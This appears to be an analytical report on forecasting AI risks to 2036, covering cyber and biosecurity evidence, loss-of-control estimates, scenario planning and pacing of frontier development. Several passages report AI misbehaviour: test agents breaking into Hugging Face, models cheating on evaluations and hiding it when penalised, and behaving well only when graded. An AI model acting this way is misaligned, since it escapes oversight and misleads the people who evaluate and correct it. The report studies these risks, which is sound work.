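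The forecast that AI would mostly strengthen existing methods has done well. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), a summary of the NCSC's latest annual review, reports that none of the AI use the agency saw in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive messages and the misuse of valid accounts. Many intruders exploited flaws that already had a fix. For most victims, then, the main weakness was their own maintenance, and attackers would have succeeded with much less capable AI.

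Official counts of cyberattacks are difficult to use as a measure of whether AI is making things worse. The NCSC handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says*. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* gives 80 for the following year. But in April 2026 the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the rate was holding at about four a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), and at that rate the total would reach 80 in twenty weeks. A change in how the agency classifies incidents seems more likely than a sudden fall in their number. The accuracy of a forecast of "more than 150 a year" would therefore depend on the agency's definitions.

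The NCSC's newest forecasts run to 2028. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agency considers it "highly likely" that criminals will have used AI-powered malware against British infrastructure by then. Paraphrasing can distort such forecasts. techUK's summary uses "likely", which means 55–75% on the official scale, while "highly likely" means 80–90%.

### Biology: expert forecasts and a laboratory trial

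There is no yearly count of AI-assisted epidemics to extrapolate from, so forecasters of biological risk have relied on expert opinion. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest such study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants then gave new estimates assuming AI had reached various levels of skill, with and without safeguards.

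In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert's baseline risk estimate was 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. In the influenza scenario, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

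Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. Tests in April 2025, months after the survey, showed that OpenAI's o3 already did. The experts knew far more about viruses than most forecasters do, but the question was about AI progress, which panels have repeatedly underestimated.

By the experts' own figures, their estimate should arguably now be 1.5%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if the condition is met can give the condition at most a 20% chance of being met in time, because 20% of 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. Once the condition is met, her estimate should rise fivefold. But when the institute surveyed a different panel after o3's result, the median risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, on a slightly broader definition that included epidemics costing $1 trillion. Perhaps few panelists knew about o3. Or perhaps they found "AI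 matches a top team of virologists" more alarming as a hypothesis than as a score that a model had already achieved without visible consequence.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI's knowledge makes a beginner competent in a laboratory, a later part of the chain. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks the participants worked without a teacher, using harmless materials, on tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus.

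Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's largest advantage was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, though even that difference could be chance (p = 0.059). People with AI also tended to get further through tasks they did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching.

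The trial is weaker evidence of safety than the headline result suggests. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. Participants also had a stocked laboratory and did not have to combine the steps into one project, so the trial does not measure whether anyone could carry out an attack. The models are now old, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running (METR, 2026).

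The results differ from those of the laboratory trial when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks for which expert scores were available. The AI models often did better alone than novices did using them. These findings are consistent with the laboratory trial, because a novice can copy an answer from a screen but needs manual skill to do laboratory work. The gap between computer and laboratory results may close before 2036. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents have outperformed the typical expert on laboratory automation tasks, and robots that carry out the agents' instructions would leave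 novices with less to do by hand.

Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would gain the knowledge measured by the virology test, but they overestimated how quickly it would help beginners do laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the laboratory trial's result. The median forecast was that 27% of people with AI would finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters the most accurate, with 16%. An analyst who raises both forecasts because "everyone underestimates AI" will make the laboratory forecast worse.

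After seeing the result, the panel lowered its median estimate of the risk in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. It also considered a future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeed, compared with 5% without. That fivefold difference in success rates raised the estimated risk only about twofold, to 0.7%, because an attacker must also want to cause an epidemic, obtain materials and avoid discovery.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates the risk through a chain of explicit steps based on historical cases, expert estimates and base rates. In its scenario, AI makes another 10% of science and engineering graduates able to produce a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 extra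 expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Halving either that figure or the added probability would halve the expected deaths. The model is useful because critics can see each such number and replace it.

### Loss of control

In the cases discussed so far, a person decides to do harm and AI helps. If an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend, no attacker has to obtain it, because it is already running inside the company. Harm then depends on whether the system tries to escape control, whether it is capable enough to succeed, and whether people notice in time and can stop it.

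Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems decide what happens on Earth, and that a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks the chance would be about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expects them to be more careful, but still considers the risk exceptionally high.

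His main reasons are that training rewards models for high scores, that models increasingly cheat to get them, and that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to hide it better. He also expects AI to speed up AI research soon. He thinks the Hugging Face incident followed much of the pattern that a takeover attempt would, although those agents were not trying to take over anything beyond their test. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer after whom the lectures are named, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control.

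Christiano said he has no quantitative model and no set of similar past events from which to calculate a probability, so any number is a personal opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). These figures imply that the yearly risk rises, since a constant 4% a year would give only 11.5% over three years. To reach 15%, the risk must average about 6% a year in the second and third years.

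These estimates can't simply be extended to 2036. At 6% a year for the remaining seven years, the ten-year total would be about 45%. If the danger fell to 1% a year after 2029 because researchers had found reliable methods of control, the total would be about 21%. Christiano calls another ten years of progress in AI itself "reasonably likely" in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

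Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to diffuse slowly, are sceptical of such forecasts. They argue that firms won't put an AI in charge of anything important until it has proved reliable in smaller matters, so dangerous faults should show up early. They also think people can keep control without perfecting the AI's goals, by limiting what it can reach, monitoring it and keeping the means to shut it off. An AI would need power to take over, and they don't think intelligence automatically brings power. In a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute project, another group of sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put the chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction by 2100 at about 0.1%, while a group of worried experts put it at about 20%. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that such an extraordinary claim needed much stronger evidence.

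The events of 2026 have weakened part of the sceptical case. If models learn to behave well when someone is grading them, reliability in small tasks is poor evidence of reliability in large ones. The Hugging Face incident also happened during testing, before any customer had to trust the agents. The argument about limits and monitoring has held up better, since people did discover what the agents had done. But undiscovered cases can't appear in the record, so this is less reassuring than it seems.

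Three years without a takeover would do little to settle the dispute. Suppose someone starts by giving equal weight to Christiano's 15% and to a sceptic who thinks the three-year risk is practically zero. After those three years, she should give the sceptic 54% (1/(1 + 0.85)) and Christiano 46%. Evidence about the intermediate links can change her mind much faster, for instance if agents start trying to avoid shutdown outside tests, or if developers find a method that reliably stops models from cheating.

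### Which links can be forecast for 2036

Access is the link an analyst can forecast most confidently. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match the best closed models at hacking. Even if that lag grew to three years, by 2036 anyone with suitable computers could run a model that hacks as well as the best closed models of 2033, unless governments or companies stopped such releases. Criminals in 2036 will therefore very likely have better hacking tools than Anthropic's partners had in April 2026.

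| Link | What a ten-year forecast can state | What needs monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI will know more than today's models about both hacking and biology | Which new skills appear, and whether novices can use them in a laboratory |
| Access | Today's most restricted abilities will very probably be widely available | The open-weight lag, theft of models, and limits on releases |
| Intent | Criminals will want money, and rival states will want access to each other's networks | Whether any group is seeking to cause mass deaths |
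| Defences | Some hospitals, utilities and small firms will still run outdated systems | How quickly attackers exploit a new flaw, and how quickly owners fix it |
| Harm | Fraud will continue to cost many billions a year | The size of the largest incidents, and near misses |

Intent changes slowly where it is already common. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC linked states to about three quarters of the more than 200 incidents affecting British infrastructure in the year to May 2026. There is little reason to expect states to lose interest in one another's networks by 2036. But so few people want to cause an epidemic that past frequencies are only a rough guide, and a single determined group could make them irrelevant.

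Defences are harder to forecast because AI will help both attackers and defenders, and the outcome depends on which side uses it faster. A utility that keeps its equipment for twenty years will probably still have some of today's weaknesses in 2036, but nobody knows whether AI will by then be repairing such systems faster than attackers can exploit them.

For rare catastrophes, an analyst can convert yearly risks into ten-year ones. A constant risk of 0.3% a year becomes 3% over ten years, and 1.5% a year becomes 14%. Neither is a forecast for 2036, because the experts gave the yearly figures for 2028 and for particular levels of AI. But the gap between them shows why monitoring is useful. A new laboratory trial every year or two could show which yearly figure is closer to the truth long before 2036, at about $1.9 million per trial, which is what METR says the 2025 trial cost.

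## Planning with scenarios when the forecast is wide

A forecast for 2036 may give substantial probability to futures that have little in common. AI might be a capable assistant whose progress slowed around 2030, or it might have been running its own research for years. A plan designed for the average of these two futures may fail in both. Many planners therefore write scenarios that describe several different futures in detail, test a plan in each, and change the parts that fail. Herman Kahn developed the technique at RAND in the 1950s to think about nuclear war, and the oil company Shell made it famous in the 1970s.

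### How the British government built its five futures

In June 2026, the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* for officials in every British department. It updates a 2023 set that the office made with help from more than 70 experts. The steps of scenario planning are clearest in the 2023 round.

The team first listed the drivers, meaning factors that are both very important and very uncertain, and settled on five. For each driver it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 2⁵, or 32, combinations. It then tested every outcome against every other and threw out the combinations whose outcomes made no sense together. From the remaining 13, the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative, and the team wrote a narrative for each.

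In 2026 the team made the effect on jobs a separate driver from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. It also scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six drivers. Six drivers with five levels each allow 15,625 combinations, so the choice of five scenarios still depends heavily on the team's judgement.

| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
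|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

"Distribution" is high when many companies and countries can build frontier AI and anyone can afford it. "Security" is high when AI stays under control and misuse is limited.

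If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in 2030. If it continues, AI matches most people at most of these tasks, and if it accelerates, AI beats experts at virtually all of them. The second scenario, in which AI completes tasks that take an experienced person a month or longer, is close to what the measured trends imply. METR measured a task time horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success in May 2026. That horizon would reach a working month in about April 2028 if it doubled every four months, or September 2029 if it doubled every seven.

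The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, but a labour ministry would need very different plans for them. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and overall unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, only half of the people AI replaces find new work. Even with a perfect forecast of capability, the ministry would not know which of the two to expect.

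The bottom of the capability scale already looks dated. A score of 1 describes AI that supports scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs on its own, but less than three months after publication, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematics may be a special case because a computer can check the answers. Still, anyone using Slow Burn now should make its AI more capable and keep the slow adoption.

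The Government Office for Science also lists findings that recur in most or all of the scenarios. Capabilities rise even where progress slows, adoption grows unevenly, much office work changes, and the United States and China keep competing. AI could cause serious and potentially existential harm if governments do nothing. But some of the findings are forecasts that don't hold in every scenario. One is that frontier development will stay highly concentrated, although many companies and countries compete at the frontier in the Open Frontier scenario. Another is that AI will become the main source of British productivity growth, but it adds very little in Slow Burn.

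### Running a plan through the scenarios

The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can stress-test a policy by adding it and seeing what difference it makes. The office also suggests adding sudden shocks and using "backcasting", in which officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there.

Suppose a ministry plans to retrain 100,000 office workers to supervise AI systems and to pay for it with taxes on wages. The plan works well in Augmented Growth, where many such jobs appear. In Slow Burn, there are few of these jobs, but few people need them. In Transformation Economy, the plan fails because the new jobs mostly require manual skill or personal contact, and because wage tax revenue falls just as more people need help. The ministry could respond by adding courses in care work and skilled trades, finding another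 source of money, and starting small with the option to expand.

A plan for 2036 also needs to be tested against changes from one scenario to another, because a ministry that tested it only in the five separate versions of 2030 would miss what may happen afterwards. The office's short outlooks to 2040 include some of these changes. After Slow Burn, a breakthrough could surprise institutions that had got used to slow progress. After Augmented Growth, the laws and habits that kept people involved in most work might stop protecting their jobs.

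The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used much the same method to develop the five scenarios in *The future of AI*. CFG reduced 25 possible drivers to nine and treated each of the nine as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. Its staff discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the results with 20 outside experts. The two main questions are whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one developer dominates. Each scenario has two endings.

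CFG describes its scenarios year by year, so readers can check them sooner. In its Plateau scenario, progress has largely stalled by late 2026. That plainly hasn't happened, so a planner can drop that scenario, though progress could still stall later.

CFG's choices also show why counting scenarios is a bad way to estimate probabilities. CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because those futures were unlikely. That is reasonable for a stress test, but it means misuse may be more common in the scenarios than CFG expects it to be in reality. Checking combinations by hand is also error-prone. CFG defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year in its list of drivers, but as at least one year when it explains why it discarded a combination.

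### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

The main criticism of scenarios is that added detail makes a story less likely but more convincing, because readers tend to judge it by how well its parts fit together. If a scenario makes ten claims, and each has an 80% chance of coming true given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all ten come true is only about 11%.

Professional forecasters make this mistake too. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe an experiment at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%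 for both events, although two events together can't be likelier than either one alone.

Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by having experts work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. The exercise made many dramatic changes seem more likely at once, so the experts' probabilities for mutually exclusive futures could add up to more than 100%. It affected open-minded experts most, although they were usually the better forecasters, apparently because people who readily see how something might happen can be persuaded that too many things are possible.

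Defenders reply that scenarios are meant to test plans, not to predict. A fire drill has to assume a fire in a particular place, and it is useful even if a fire there is unlikely. Sarma and colleagues make a similar comparison with defence planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Scenarios without probabilities can help planners find weaknesses in a plan, but not decide how much to spend on fixing them. A ministry with a limited budget would treat a 1% chance of the Take-Off scenario very differently from a 30% chance. Neither the Government Office for Science nor CFG gives probabilities, so readers will supply their own, probably after reading the scenarios. A simple precaution is to write down probabilities for slow, middling and fast progress before reading them, and to check afterwards that any revised figures still add up to 100%.

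### Whether scenarios improve decisions

The most famous success of scenario planning was at Shell, where Pierre Wack's team presented managers in the early 1970s with scenarios in which oil prices rose sharply. Former Shell planners say this helped the company react quickly to the 1973 oil shock. But nobody knows how Shell would have done without the scenarios, and companies whose scenarios were useless have little reason to publicise them.

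Experiments give modest support for scenario planning. In Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after building scenarios, which helps people who start out overconfident. In a 2013 experiment by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, a scenario exercise made people less sensitive to how a problem was worded and, by the researchers' measure, improved their decisions. Neither study followed real organisations for ten years to see whether their plans turned out better.

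The Government Office for Science says departments have used its 2023 scenarios widely and keep asking for them. This suggests demand, but officials might like a tool that doesn't improve their decisions. A department could collect better evidence by recording its plan and budget before a scenario exercise, noting what it changed and why, and checking a few years later whether the changes helped. Giving the exercise to only some teams and comparing their results with the others' would be better still.

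### Choosing a plan without agreeing on probabilities

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a more systematic approach at RAND, now called robust decision making, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The analyst starts with a few possible plans and uses a computer model to test each one in thousands of futures. When a plan fails in some of them, she looks for what those futures have in common, changes the plan to deal with them, and tests it again. The aim is a plan that does reasonably well across the whole range, even if it is not the best in any one future. To plan for AI, she could test a plan on all 15,625 combinations of the British scores and discard the implausible ones later, though she would need a model of how each combination affects the plan.

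The example below uses invented costs, in billions of pounds, that include both what a government spends on preparing for AI and the damage it fails to prevent.

| Plan | Slow future | Middle future | Fast future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 30 | 100 | 80 |
| Prepare fully now | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Prepare in stages | 10 | 15 | 45 | 25 |

Regret is how much more a plan costs than the best plan for the same future. Waiting costs 100 in the fast future, where full preparation would cost 20, so its regret there is 80. Full preparation has its largest regret, 40, in the slow future, where waiting would cost nothing. Preparing in stages never has a regret above 25, so a planner who wants the smallest maximum regret would choose it, without having to estimate how likely each future is.

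Probabilities show when a better forecast would change the decision. Suppose everyone agrees that the middle future has a 30% chance, and call the chance of the fast one f. The average costs are then

- Wait: 9 + 100f
- Prepare fully now: 34 − 20f
- Prepare in stages: 11.5 + 35f

Preparing in stages is the cheapest option if the probability of the fast future, f, is between about 4% and 41%. Below that range waiting is cheaper, and above it full preparation is cheaper. Two experts who put f at 10% and 35% therefore don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should prepare in stages. If their estimates were 35% and 45%, they would choose different plans, and it would be worth paying for more research.

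The same figures limit how much any forecast is worth. If f is 30%, staging costs 22 on average. A government that knew which future was coming would pay 0, 15 or 20, for an average of 10.5. It should therefore pay at most 11.5 for a perfect forecast, and nothing for one that could only move f from 30% to 35%.

The result depends on the costs, which people may dispute as much as the probabilities. If staging cost more than 60 in the fast future instead of 45, its largest regret would exceed 40 and the rule would select full preparation. Staging could easily cost that much if the government noticed the fast future too late to carry out the second stage. The rule also gives unlikely and likely futures equal weight, and no sum of money properly represents a catastrophe that might end human control over the future. Anyone who thinks such a catastrophe is a serious possibility should treat preventing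 it as a requirement for every plan.

### When to look again

A staged plan has to state what would start the next stage. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete, observable triggers, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean revisiting plans that assume slow progress.

The same review later warns against automatic "trip wires". AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, but no single achievement changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to set in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger starts a reassessment and leaves the response to the people conducting it.

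The threshold also needs a scoring rule. GPT-5.6 Sol would have reached a trigger of two working weeks (80 hours) or fallen short of it, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. "Half of AI research" is even vaguer because it doesn't specify which work to count. AI writes nearly all of Anthropic's code, but people still make most of the important research decisions.

Sarma and colleagues would continue support for research whatever the forecast. Security policy has to respond to what AI can do, while help for workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible. Governments still need to prepare that help in advance, because new unemployment insurance or retraining schemes take years to set up. Preparing too much can also do harm. Badly designed rules can favour large companies, hold back open-weight models and obstruct defensive uses of AI, and the mere possibility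 of a catastrophe could justify almost any amount of spending.

This advice is sensible, but the review's factual claims need checking against their sources. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models did most of the drafting, with people directing, checking and revising it. The review's explanation of the 2116 date for the full automation of labour is wrong, and its table of indicators is out of date. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues rated AI's ability to carry out complex security-related operations on its own as limited, but a few months later OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face.

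A trigger has to go off early enough to leave time for the response, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes political institutions as slow. Suppose a government needs 18 months to carry out its second stage and wants to finish before AI can do month-long tasks with 80% success. If the task time horizon doubles every four months, it will double 4.5 times in those 18 months, so the trigger has to be set at about 7 hours, roughly 1/23 of the month-long threshold. On that trend, AI passed 7 hours around October 2026. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the trigger can be set at about 27 hours, which AI would not reach until early 2028.

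The list below is a draft for a government that has chosen to prepare in stages. The thresholds are judgements.

| Indicator | Latest figure | Reassess if | Next review | What to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% task time horizon, counting cheating as failure | 3.1 hours (May 2026) | Above 7 hours | January 2027, then every three months | Starting the second stage |
| Pace of progress at a leading company, as outside evaluators estimate it | About twice the earlier pace | Three times, without a matching rise in compute | May 2027, then every six months | The chance of the fast future |
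| Lag of open-weight models on hacking tests | 4 to 7 months | Under 3 months | June 2027, then every six months | Deadlines for fixing software flaws |
| Novices with AI completing core laboratory tasks | 5%, against 7% without AI | AI at least triples the success rate in a new trial | December 2027 | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
| Share of work hours that AI assists | 6.3% | Above 12% | December 2027 | Unemployment insurance and retraining |

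Every indicator needs a fixed review date as well as a threshold, because a measurement can fail without crossing the threshold. For example, a set of tasks can become too easy, or a company can redact evidence or stop giving evaluators access. If a figure is missing when its review is due, the planner should hold the review anyway and treat the missing figure as a reason for concern.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

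Acting on a forecast can change whether it comes true, as when a government prevents the predicted outcome or a company helps bring it about. Moore's Law is the standard example of the second effect. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a pace he later revised to every two years. Chip companies began to plan around the trend because any that fell behind would lose to competitors. Sarma and colleagues note that Moore later called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

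Investment in AI works in a similar way. If investors expect rapid progress, they pay for data centres, and the extra compute helps produce that progress. Spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. Forecasts can't account for all of the increase, because revenue was also growing quickly. The process can also run in reverse, as in the Slow Burn scenario, where a fall in AI companies' share prices in 2028 leads developers to put more effort into selling existing models and less into building better ones. A forecast of compute in 2036 therefore depends partly on what investors will believe about AI before then.

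*AI 2027* warned about the dangers of an AI race, and its readers included Vice President JD Vance, who told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked whether the United States might need to pause, Vance worried that China would carry on. Reading about the dangers of a race can therefore make someone more worried about losing it. Two of the scenario's authors were also among CFG's 20 experts, and CFG used the scenario's compute projections as upper limits, so similarities between *AI 2027* and CFG's work are weak evidence that either is right.

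The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, is now openly trying to change the outcome that scenario describes. Its *How to pace the US frontier* proposes ways to delay dangerous AI, and *AI 2040: Plan A* sets out an international plan. If the plan works, *AI 2027* will look like a bad prediction, a result the group would welcome.

A forecast that changes behaviour can still be accurate if the forecaster allows for the reaction, as Herbert Simon showed for election forecasts in 1954. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a major cyberattack has a 40% chance if nobody issues a warning, and that each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough defensive work to reduce the chance by half a point. If an agency publishes 40%, the chance falls to 20%, whereas if it publishes 27%, the chance falls to about 27% and the forecast is accurate. But the accurate forecast leaves the country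 in more danger. The agency would do better to publish a conditional forecast, giving 40% if nobody acts and the lower figures that particular defences would achieve.

### What Anthropic's delay changed

Warnings about AI have begun to affect the companies that build it. In June 2026 Anthropic said AI might soon be able to improve itself and suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing development. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not think this was a genuine call to slow down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

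On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies should slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

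The delay was probably not a response to METR's published report on Anthropic's acceleration. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in a share filing on 26 October, ten days before the report came out. But METR was working inside the company at the time, so managers may have known what it was finding.

A six-week delay to Anthropic's training run seems to have little effect on AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Model to estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a delay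 can use up much of one company's lead while hardly changing when somebody builds dangerous AI.

Anthropic is also trying a rule that may matter more. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone |
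|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |

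These are Lifland's medians, and the ranges around them are wide. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that researchers could carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They also point out that four months is much less than the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped to gain. Their agreement with Lifland is weaker support than it seems, because both used the AI Futures Project's model.

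No single one of these delays would change a forecast for 2036 much. A longer slowdown that every leading company joined could, but forecasters would need to know it was happening. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. If these evaluators could publish the planned and actual start dates of each large training run, forecasters could at least measure the next delay.
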